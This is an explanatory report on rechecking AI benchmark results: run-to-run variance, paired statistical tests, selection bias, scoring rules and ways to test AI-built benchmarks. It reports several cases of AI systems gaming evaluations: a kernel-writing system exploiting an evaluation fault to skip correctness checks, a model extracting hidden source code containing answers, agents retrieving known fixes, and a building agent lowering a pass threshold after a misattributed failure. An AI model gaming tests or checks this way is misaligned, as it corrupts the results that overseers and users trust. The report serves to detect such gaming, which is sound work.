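If the code does not run, the release is incomplete, but the claim may still be true. The report should give the first error and list any results obtained after repairs separately. Repairs are usually worth trying, since Vangala and colleagues needed only about 15 minutes per failed project. But they can change what the rerun tests. For example, if the contract study stops with a length error and the checker shortens the contracts for both methods, the new comparison is fairer than the original but no longer reproduces it.

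When the code runs but the numbers differ, the checker's setup may be the cause. Anthropic began its tests because its Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. The main cause was its cluster, which stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its resource limit, while the leaderboard's machines let tasks exceed it briefly. A checker should match the package versions, harness, machine limits and model before attributing a difference to the original work. A statistical test can then help judge whether any remaining difference is too large to be chance.

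When a rerun matches the original result for the wrong reason, the problem is the hardest kind to notice, because few people investigate a match. Kapoor and colleagues found an example in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. An agent in the benchmark's official code had some of the test tasks as examples in its prompt, so anyone who reran that agent would have got the same inflated score. The team found the leak only when they analysed the logs, after paying for the runs, and then excluded the agent.

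Open network access can have the same effect. Jain, who works on the coding tool Cursor, tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real bugs with public fixes. With the later project history removed and internet access restricted, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A rerun with the network open would probably produce the higher scores again, because the fixes are still online.

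The restrictions could also block legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. But the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under them, which suggests that an agent can usually manage without that access. An AI auditor judged that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions had retrieved the known fix. Its score fell by much less than that under the restrictions, which suggests that it could have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

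### How outsiders overturned the AI CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and improve kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders tried to verify the speed-ups and couldn't. The company then admitted that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

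A speed-up only counts if the kernel still gives the right answer, since a kernel that skips the work can look extremely fast if nothing checks its output. Rerunning Sakana's evaluation code on a clean machine would probably have confirmed the false speed-ups, because the fault was in that code. Catching them required testing the kernels' output independently of that code.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) later measured how much faulty tests can inflate such results. They ran a new kernel-writing system on 200 tasks from KernelBench. Some kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster, and the average speed-up was 3.13 times. The average fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known flaws.

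One flaw was that KernelBench tested each kernel on a single input configuration, so a kernel could pass and still fail on inputs of another size. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats this as a gap between the claim and the test, since the kernel is supposed to work for a range of sizes. The test therefore has to include sizes that the system did not have while writing the kernel. Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs and starting values, on which their best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch.

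A checker can also catch impossible speeds without knowing how the kernel cheated. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) estimates a minimum running time from the hardware. Dividing the number of calculations by the processor's top speed gives one minimum, and dividing the amount of data by the memory's speed gives another. A legitimate kernel can't run faster than the larger of the two allows, so the check flags any kernel whose time is more than 10% below it. This can catch shortcuts that a correctness test misses. In one KernelBench task the right answer is always zero, so a kernel that writes zeros without calculating anything passes the correctness test. But the limit is only an estimate, and a kernel that skips just part of the work may still be slow enough to pass.

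## Decide whether the rerun agrees with the original

Suppose a team reports that its agent solved 67 of 100 benchmark tasks, and a checker who has matched the machine, harness and model gets 59. Whether the two results agree depends on how much the score varies between runs of the same setup, and on exactly what the team claimed.

### Why an honest rerun gives a different number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random, so two runs from the same prompt can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, which should give identical text every time.

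In practice, setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 answers to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differ because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.

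The lab also wrote versions of the model's operations that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, a program for serving models, builds on this work. These versions only help checkers who run the model themselves, and different hardware can still change the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of graphics processors also affect the answers, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

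Agents amplify small differences between runs because each step builds on the last. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each setup, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and temperature 0 did not narrow the spread. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Scores on single tasks can vary much more than scores on whole benchmarks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on one office task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run started from an identical environment.

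Lowering the temperature also changes what the run measures. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested fell from 31% to 20% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, so a checker should keep the original setting.

Repeated runs measure the combined variation from sampling and rounding. They are less useful for detecting whether a company has changed its hosted model. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents dozens of times on one task through hosted models. For one model, the first and second halves of the runs had the same average, which suggests that nothing important changed between them. A checker can make the same comparison, but new runs can't recreate the model that the original study used months earlier.

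Repeating the same tasks also cannot show how the score would change with different ones. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions, *V*q, and a part from variation in the model's answers to the same question, *V*a. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each, the variance is (*V*q + *V*a/*K*)/*n*. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, *V*q is 1/12 and *V*a is 1/6. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and answering it four times cuts the variance by half. Repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions and shrinks only with more questions.

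### The same gap can earn two verdicts

The simplest comparison treats the scores, 67 and 59 out of 100, as coming from independent samples. The standard error of the difference is √(0.67 × 0.33/100 + 0.59 × 0.41/100), or 0.068, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 points. The observed drop is 8 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a 5-point gain to a 21-point loss.

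This margin is too wide for a rerun because it is calculated as if each run drew its own tasks. Both runs used the same 100 tasks, and a task that is easy in one run is usually easy in the other. Comparing the runs task by task removes the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

The McNemar test compares the two runs when each task is scored as a pass or a fail. It uses only the tasks that one run passed and the other failed, since the rest don't favour either run. If the runs differ only by chance, each of these tasks was equally likely to switch from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split between the two directions at least as uneven as the one observed.

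Suppose 14 tasks were solved only in the original and 6 only in the rerun. If each of these 20 tasks was equally likely to go either way, the probability that six or fewer would be solved only in the rerun is 0.058. Doubling it to cover equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 0.115. For a split of 10 and 2, the same calculation gives p = 0.039.

| | More switching | Less switching |
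|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 53 | 57 |
| Solved only in the original | 14 | 10 |
| Solved only in the rerun | 6 | 2 |
| Solved in neither | 27 | 31 |
| Exact two-sided p | 0.115 | 0.039 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the drop | −1 to 17 points | 1 to 15 points |

The gap is 8 points in both columns. In the first, six of the 20 tasks that switched did so in the rerun's favour, so a lot of switching happens for no systematic reason, and a net loss of 8 isn't very surprising. In the second, only 12 tasks switched, so the same net loss is surprising. The records should include the result for each task, because a checker can't distinguish the two cases from the totals alone.

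One task can change the verdict. If the rerun in the second column had solved one more of the tasks that the original missed, p would be 0.092. Reporting the interval and the p-value is better than reporting only "agrees" or "disagrees".

The test also assumes that tasks switch independently. If a server outage makes eight tasks fail together, the p-value will be small even though the agent is just as good as before. A small p-value is therefore a reason to read the traces of the tasks that switched.

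Related tasks cause a similar problem. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Repeated runs of the same task are also related. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes running five tasks three times each with two configurations, then averaging the repeats and comparing five pairs of scores rather than fifteen. In an earlier single run, one configuration led by an average of 0.054. Its advantage on one task was 0.300, which adds 0.060 to the five-task average, more than the whole lead.

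### How many runs a comparison needs

Halving the difference you want to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs you need. At the typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured (a standard deviation of 1.5 points), an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs of each agent. A 2-point difference takes nine runs of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

Work produced by agents has an additional source of variation. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods in which a system improves an agent's prompts, notes or harness. Scoring the same improved agent twice gives different results, with a standard deviation σ. Running the whole improvement process again also produces a different agent, whose true quality varies with a standard deviation τ. Rerunning released code shows only the first kind of variation, while rerunning the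 agent that wrote it shows both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two methods, each needs about

*N* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84)/Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

independent runs. Across 171 results in nine papers, the proposed method led its closest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results came with an estimate of variance. Detecting a lead of that size would take about five runs of each method on the steadiest of four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run per method, a results table for Terminal-Bench would put the best of four methods on top only 33% of the time, when guessing would manage 25%.

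### When the original was the best of many attempts

Suppose a system's true average is 50 and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 20 runs will average about 53.7, because the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. A rerun has an expected score of 50, which is 3.7 points lower. A checker who doesn't know about the other 19 runs might look for a fault in the rerun, when the drop comes only from having selected the best original run.

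If the 20 attempts were different versions of the system, the winner may really be better. A holdout can test this because its tasks weren't used to choose the winner. If all the versions are equally good, the winner's expected score on an equally hard holdout is 50 again. If the winner is better, the real part of its lead remains. But choosing the version with the best holdout score brings the bias back.

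Zeng and colleagues estimated how much of such a gain is real. They generated 100 candidate skills (written instructions for an agent) and tested each one 16 times on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. Choosing the best skill for each task raised the estimated success rate from 49.2%, for a random skill, to 61.8%. They then calculated that the same procedure would give a rate only about 3.4 points lower if all the skills were equally good, so most of the 12.6-point rise was luck.

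Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that selection worked for agents improving a program that predicts flight delays. Each finished program's score, measured on a million flights the agents never saw, is the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on separate data, raised the median score from 0.741 to 0.749. The gain held up because the attempts produced different programs, whose scores varied about 20 times as much as the scoring noise. Three attempts were still too few to rank the agents, because the weaker of two agents using the same model had the higher three-run average 28–44% of the time.

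A holdout only tests whether a result carries over to the kinds of data it contains. The held-out flights came from the same year as the data the agents used to choose their improvements. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

Reporting a typical run avoids the problem. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, runs each task three times and reports the median. An agent's reward on one task varies by 6.9–13.2 points on average, but its overall score varies by only 0.6–3.9 points between rounds, and the ranking of the eight agents barely changes.

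### Set the rules before the rerun

Before seeing any results, a checker should write down how large a difference still counts as agreement, how to treat failures, and how many runs to do. Otherwise, the checker's trust or distrust of the authors can influence whether an 8-point difference is judged close enough.

The tolerance should be based on the claim and what depends on it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning around the smallest difference that would change a decision. In the contract study, the checker might decide that the rerun supports the claimed 8-point lead if method A leads by at least 5 points, supports only the claim that A is better if it leads by less, and contradicts the claim if A doesn't lead.

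A result of "not significantly different" doesn't show that two scores are equal. In the example with 14 and 6 switches, the data are consistent with no drop and with a drop of 17 points. A small rerun makes this worse, since ten tasks will hardly ever show a significant difference. To show agreement, the checker needs an equivalence test, which passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, normally a 90% interval, lies within the tolerance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be a false alarm. A checker can do the same with two sets of their own runs.

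Showing equivalence takes more data than people expect. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and 20 of the 100 tasks switch by chance between identical runs, which gives each run's score a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If the two systems are truly equal, eight runs of each have roughly an 80% chance of showing that they agree within the tolerance. If the original has only one run, no number of reruns is enough, because the margin of error from that one score is already 5.2 points. The checker can still find a clear disagreement but can't establish agreement within 5 points.

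The failure rules should cover crashes, timeouts, retries and cheating. Suppose five of the 100 tasks crashed in the rerun because of a problem with the checker's machine. Counting them as failures gives 59%, and dropping them gives 59 of 95, or 62%. Running them again could give anything from 59% to 64%. Each rule is defensible only if the checker chose it in advance and applies it to the original as well.

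The number of runs needs a limit, because a checker who keeps adding runs until the scores match will eventually get a match. Testing many claims also produces some significant differences by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across every pair of models, including comparisons the user might not have reported.

### When a scoring decision matters more than chance

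METR, which evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

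| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest and far outside its interval. Two checkers could regrade the same traces without arithmetic mistakes, and one could report 11 hours while the other reports 270. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which rule to use. Discarding the attempts isn't a neutral compromise, because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

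Counting cheating as failure seems the best default, since the score should show whether a model can do the task within the rules. This may understate the ability of a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Reporting the result under each scoring rule shows readers how much it depends on that choice.

Cheating affects the best score much more than the average. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing those ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the differences between the averages. Anyone who picks the top run should therefore check it for violations first.

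Even a large, repeatable gain can come from a flaw in the scorer. Zeng and colleagues examined improvement methods with reported gains of 10 to 40 points, well beyond the noise. Adding a single sentence to the original agent's instructions recovered a median of 90% of the gain, often because the scorer accepted only one answer format. When they repaired the scorers and regraded the same systems, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

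### What a claim of "state of the art" needs

A rerun can confirm a score without confirming the claim that it is "state of the art". Among papers accepted in 2025, the share of abstracts that mention the phrase ranged from 20% at ACL, a language conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than the best average score. They may also expect a meaningful lead, wins on most tasks, and a ranking that stays the same after small changes to the benchmark.

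Oh turned these expectations into three tests and applied them to pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards:

- **Effect size** is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the lead across tasks. It has to exceed 0.2.
- **Win rate** is the share of tasks on which the higher-ranked model does better. It has to exceed 60%.
- **Breakdown point** is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would reverse the ranking. It has to exceed 20%.

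About 52% of all 1,702 pairs failed at least one test. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting leaderboard. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims that one model beats another are concentrated. Using all 57 subjects instead of seven barely reduced the failures.

The ten leaderboards come from seven benchmarks, because Oh splits one into three and scores another in two ways. Both leaderboards for language models had failure rates below 50%. Oh also states that the rates stay above 50% even with the most lenient thresholds, but this can't be true of each leaderboard separately, since four are below 50% at the standard thresholds.

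The tests measure how evenly a lead is spread over tasks, so they can't show whether a second run would reproduce it. A model that wins by a wide margin on half the tasks could fail the tests and still lead in every rerun. The win rate also counts ties as losses, so it works better for scores averaged over groups of tasks than for single pass-or-fail tasks.

Oh proposes that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" when that is all they have shown, and report win rates and effect sizes with it. Reviewers would check whether the wording matches the statistics, and leaderboards would show win rates or confidence intervals beside the averages. Oh wants conferences to put this in their reviewer guidelines and submission checklists, because authors who tone down their claims on their own are at a disadvantage to those who don't. Oh doesn't want to make passing the three tests a condition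 for publication, and accepts that averages help people choose a model. None of this requires new experiments, so a checker with the per-task scores can apply the tests before deciding whether to pay for a rerun.

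## Test an AI-built benchmark before using its scores

A benchmark's scores can be stable across reruns and still measure the wrong thing. Some tasks may be impossible, or the scorer may reject correct answers. Agents that build benchmarks usually run automatic checks for such faults, but an outsider needs to know what those checks miss and which further tests to run.

### How Benchmark Factory accepts a benchmark

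Benchmark Factory, the system that Shahidi and colleagues built at Meta, is a good first example because its developers also tried to make it fail. It works in six steps.

1. Write the sourcing query. Once the query has selected the tasks, the building agent sets aside about 20% of them as a holdout.

2. Run a ladder of models. Four models attempt every task. For four of the five benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.7 was on the top rung, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 shared the middle one, and Opus 4.5 was at the bottom. The order comes from release dates and public results.

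3. Check the order and the difficulty. Each model has to pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than any model on a lower rung. Every pass rate also has to lie between 10% and 85%, because a benchmark that every model passes or fails can't separate them. The differences don't have to be statistically significant, since benchmarks of about 100 tasks rarely manage that.

4. Repair what failed. The agent first rewrites the query, then changes how the tasks are presented, fixes the pipeline, and removes individual tasks if they are defective. It moves the pass threshold last. A new query brings in different tasks by a stated rule, whereas a new threshold can rescale the same answers until they look right.

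5. Leave the scorer and the expected order alone, unless evidence from outside the benchmark, such as running the code, justifies a change.

6. Compare with the holdout. The agent sees the holdout results each round but may not base repairs on them. A person reviews every acceptance and takes over after five failed rounds.

In one benchmark, Opus 4.7 first passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, so their scores were too close. The agent rewrote the query to select larger changes, covering three to six files and at least 50 lines. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks in the working set, and Opus then passed 67% and Sonnet 59%. In two other benchmarks, the models ranked in the right order but the top model passed too many tasks, so the agent raised the threshold from 60 to 75.

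The rule about changing the threshold last came from a mistake during the system's development. Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the setup contained an invalid model name. The building agent attributed the score to a lack of ability and lowered the threshold from 80 to 60. The benchmark then passed, and the team had to retract it.

### Testing a circular check

The acceptance check is circular. It assumes that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6 at this work, and the agent keeps changing the tasks until the results match that ranking. If an older model were better at one team's code, the system would treat the result as a fault. In one candidate benchmark, the bottom model beat a middle one in two rounds and on the holdout. The team rejected the candidate, and its replacement used a newer ladder without the bottom model, so nobody found out whether the reversal was real. Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge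 the circularity and call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

The holdouts offer little protection because those with recorded results had only 21 to 24 graded tasks. Models and settings not used in construction provide better evidence. The team froze the benchmarks, drew new tasks and predicted the direction of two comparisons before making them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of about 550 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort, a difference of 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2). Across the five developer groups, nine of the ten separate comparisons went in the predicted direction.

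These results make it unlikely that the benchmarks only reflect quirks of the four Claude models. But GPT-5.5 also did the scoring, so it may have favoured its own work. The comparison of effort levels avoids this problem because it uses the same Claude model on both sides. Both comparisons assume that newer models and higher effort are better, so a benchmark that rewarded some other trait of newer models could still pass.

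The team deliberately broke five scorers, including the one that read only the agent's account. The table shows how the normal scorer and the five broken ones scored the same attempts at 52 tasks from one benchmark. The last column counts how many of the five pairs of models from different rungs had average scores in the expected order.

| What the team changed | Pass rates of the four models | Pairs in order |
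|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64–73% | 5 of 5 |
| Compared each attempt with another task's reference | 0% | 0 of 5 |
| Scored the agent's account instead of its code | 90–96% | 5 of 5 |
| Gave the scorer no reference | 90–100% | 5 of 5 |
| Scored only the length of the change | 54–65% | 3 of 5 |
| Lowered the pass threshold to 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | 5 of 5 |

The acceptance checks rejected all five broken versions, but they also rejected the normal scorer, which met the 5-point margin for only three of the five pairs. The team had expected trouble with so few tasks and had set a looser rule before rescoring. Under that rule, the normal scorer passed and the broken versions still failed.

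Three of the broken versions put every pair in the right order, so only the limits on difficulty caught them. A higher threshold can get around those limits. For example, the scorer that reads only the agent's account passes the checks if the threshold is exactly 94. The thresholds in the accepted benchmarks were between 60 and 80, but a checker should still ask how often the threshold changed and why.

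The team tested how often chance alone would produce the required order by shuffling the results of Opus 4.7 at four effort settings within each task. This preserved task difficulty but made the four "models" interchangeable. Random sets of 96 tasks passed the checks in at most 0.22% of single attempts and 1.4% of series of five attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for an accepted benchmark. However, the simulation only redraws tasks, whereas the real agent reads the results and chooses repairs that will restore the order.

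Finally, three engineers reviewed 30 tasks, with one engineer per task. They rated 15 good, nine acceptable and six poor. Four of the poor tasks were unclear or left out something the agent needed to know. The automatic checks are poorly suited to finding this fault, because a missing requirement can lower every model's pass rate by a similar amount without changing the models' ranking. Because the sample is small, the share of poor tasks in the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%.

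The engineers judged 40 of the scorer's 58 verdicts correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. They could see the scorer's reasoning and the models' names, which may have made them more likely to agree with the scorer. No outsider can repeat the review, because the tasks contain Meta's private code.

### When the builder selects for failure

Some systems try to make tasks as hard as possible instead of ranking models. In *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents build benchmarks of scientific data analysis. An agent first decides which skill to test, then plans a question, its data files and a way to compute the answer. Three solver runs attempt the finished task, and a judge reads their work. The agent revises the task if the judge finds it ambiguous or if any run solves it, for up to ten rounds. The system keeps one version of each task, preferring harder versions.

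In computational biology, ten models averaged 79.8% on a benchmark written by people and 57.4% on 50 tasks built with Claude Opus 4.8. Part of this 22.4-point gap comes from selection, because the AI-built tasks were filtered for Opus 4.8's failures and the human-written ones weren't. Suppose a model always solves 80 tasks in a pool of 100 and never solves the other 20. If a builder keeps only the tasks that the model failed three times, the model's score drops from 80% to 0% although no task has changed.

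Selecting tasks that one model failed should lower that model's score most, and in computational biology it did. Opus 4.8 fell by 39.7 points, from 90.4% on the human-written benchmark to 50.7% on the AI-built one, while the other nine models fell by 20.5 points on average. Much of the difficulty therefore carries over to other models, but the result depends heavily on which model builds the tasks. On 50 tasks built with GPT-5.6 Sol by the same method, the average score was 74.1%, only 5.7 points below the average on the human-written benchmark. Six of the ten scores on the human-written benchmark also come from a public leaderboard where the models ran at a different or unreported reasoning effort, so the tasks don't account for all of the gap.

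The selection can even reverse a ranking. Across the three scientific fields, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 4.8 by 77.5% to 62.3% on the tasks built with Opus 4.8, but loses by 78.9% to 82.3% on the tasks built with GPT-5.6 Sol. Because each model loses on the benchmark built with it, neither benchmark is enough to determine which model is better.

A model may also fail a task three times through bad luck. If it has an even chance of solving the task, it will fail three times in a row one time in eight, and ten rounds give it many opportunities to do so. In one of the paper's materials science experiments, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 35.0% of its attempts at the tasks it built, but it scored 62.0% on the finished materials benchmark. If these are the same tasks, many were easier than they looked during construction.

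A system that rewards tasks the solver fails will also keep tasks with wrong reference answers, since a solver that answers them correctly appears to fail. The judge is supposed to prevent this, but the same model writes the task, attempts it and judges it. GPT-6 Astra, another company's model that had no part in building the benchmark, matched 81.0% of the reference answers in the biology set built with Opus 4.8, which is some evidence that most answers are right.

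The quality ratings are less reassuring. Kim and colleagues report that the generated tasks are better on average than the human-written ones, but the raters were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that built the generated ones. In materials science, the raters gave the human-written tasks 4.76 out of 5 for having a clear, checkable answer, but gave the tasks built with Opus 4.8 only 3.49. The generated tasks still averaged higher because the raters judged them more useful and better suited to agents.

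In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to separate hard tasks from broken ones. In their system, the building agent's own reference solution must score at least 0.9 before any solver starts. Models outside the building loop then attempt the tasks, and the builder never sees their results. On the final version of one benchmark, the builder's model scored 43.5 out of 100 and an outside model scored 39.1, so the tasks weren't hard only for the builder's model. Automated reviewers rejected an earlier version, which had the lowest score up to that point, because they doubted that its tasks were feasible. Without human direction, the agent built a benchmark so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0.

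In *GDPevo*, described by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), the only human work was collecting existing benchmarks as source material. Agents running on GPT-5.5 did the rest, and doubled the benchmark from 120 to 240 tasks in two days. It tests whether an agent can learn a company's unwritten rules from five training tasks and apply them to five new ones. Before accepting a group of tasks, the pipeline checks three scores on the new ones:

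- An agent without training should score roughly 40–60%.
- Studying the training tasks and their answers should raise the score by about 10 to 30 points.
- The final score should stay below 80%.

Five of six reviewing agents also have to approve the group, but all six use one model and may share its blind spots.

These rules partly determine the findings. Zhou and colleagues report that studying the training answers is the most reliable way to learn, and that even the best agents fall far short of what is possible. But the pipeline had rejected groups where studying the answers didn't help and groups where the agent scored too well after studying them.

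In a check worth copying, the researchers gave a model all the hidden rules along with the training answers. It scored 91.6%, so most of the tasks are solvable. They used a model because they did not have experts in all the fields involved. Without experts, it is unclear whether the remaining 8.4% reflects the model's mistakes or faulty tasks.

### Four control tests

An outsider with the tasks and the scorer can run four tests without knowing how the benchmark was built.

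| Test | What the checker does | Expected score | What another result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank answers | Sends empty answers to the scorer | Close to zero | The scorer gives credit by default |
| Reference answers | Sends the reference answers through the whole scoring process | Full marks | The scorer rejects right answers, or the references are wrong |
| Missing information | Runs models without the files, database layout or tool descriptions that the task depends on | No better than guessing | The question gives the answer away, or the models have memorised it |
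| Do-nothing agent | Runs an agent that stops immediately | Close to zero | The environment starts in the finished state, or the scorer rewards inaction |

The tests with blank and reference answers usually need no model runs. Reference answers have to go through the same steps as a model's answers, including the extraction of the final answer from the surrounding text, which can also fail. Unlike the blank-answer test, the do-nothing agent also tests the environment. If a database is already correct at the start, a scorer that checks its final state will pass an agent that did nothing. Some tasks call for inaction, like the refusals in τ-bench. For these, the scorer has to require an explanation or other sign that the agent understood the request.

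The missing-information test needs new model runs, and its result is harder to interpret. If a model scores 60% with the database layout and 45% without it, it may not need the layout for most of its score. It may have memorised the data, picked up hints in the questions or used general knowledge, so the checker has to read the tasks it solved without the layout.

A faulty scorer can pass all four tests. In the contract study, the scorer accepted any answer that contained the reference text. It would reject a blank answer and accept the reference, but it would also accept an answer that listed every date in the contract. A checker should therefore also try wrong answers designed for the specific scorer. Shahidi and colleagues did this on 142 tasks. Their scorer always passed the engineers' own change and never passed a change that only added a comment, a change taken from another task, or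 padding of the right length, but it passed 8–28% of attempts that contained only the first half of the changed files.

None of these tests would reveal Meta's under-specified tasks, because the engineers' change contains the details that the description left out and therefore passes. To find them, somebody has to attempt a sample of tasks from the descriptions alone.

### Agents rarely run these tests unprompted

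AIMultiple, a commercial analyst firm, asked 16 models to build two benchmarks each, one on turning questions into database queries and one on choosing the right software tool. Kalelioğlu (2026) reports the results for all 32 in *Agentic IT*. Each agent had to write at least 24 test cases and a scorer, and run four named models twice on every case. AIMultiple also told the agents to decide which quality standards a benchmark should meet and to show that theirs did.

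All 32 scorers reproduced their own tables of results from the saved answers, but none of the 32 benchmarks passed the checks for blank answers, reference answers or missing information. They failed because the agents had left these tests out or hadn't shown that they ran them, so some of the scorers might still correctly give no credit for a blank answer. Reproducing a table therefore doesn't show that the scorer works.

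The prompt for the main study didn't mention the three tests. In a pilot whose prompt named them all, the agent ran them for both topics. The pilot used a single setup with one model, but anyone commissioning a benchmark can easily add the same request. The main study's benchmarks also tended to be too easy. The agents never saw the rubric's target, which was for the strongest model to score between 40% and 60%. That model scored above 60% on 30 of the 32 benchmarks.

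The study's quality ratings need more caution. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 disagreed on 195 of the 672 points that code couldn't check. Sol passed 54.8% of the points and Opus passed 82.6%. A third model, Grok 4.6, settled the disagreements. Nine of the 16 models that built benchmarks were made by the same companies as the three judges. Kalelioğlu found no clear evidence of favouritism, but that analysis left out Grok's votes. The finding about the missing tests is probably more reliable than the overall scores, since the count was zero out of 32 for every test.

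### Human-built benchmarks fail too

Zhu and colleagues turned their requirements for valid tasks and valid scores into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, then applied it to ten popular benchmarks built by people. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in how they judged success, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs covered too few cases.

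The checklist includes the main ideas of the control tests and adds further precautions. It asks developers to supply a program that solves each task automatically, to clear leftover files between tasks, and to keep the answers where agents can't reach them. It also suggests looking for odd patterns in early trials. If agents solve the hard tasks but fail the easy ones, the hard tasks may contain a shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 points.

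The ten benchmarks were popular ones chosen to cover a range of abilities, so these results don't give a failure rate for human-built benchmarks in general. Kalelioğlu also applied a different standard from Zhu and colleagues, so comparing their results can't establish whether people or agents build better benchmarks.

### Self-bias

A model may have an advantage on a benchmark it wrote, and a further advantage if it also scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured these two effects separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three translated them into English. For each translation, the researchers ranked the models from first to third. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. A bias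 of −0.5 means that a model ranks, on average, half a place higher on its own benchmark than on the others.

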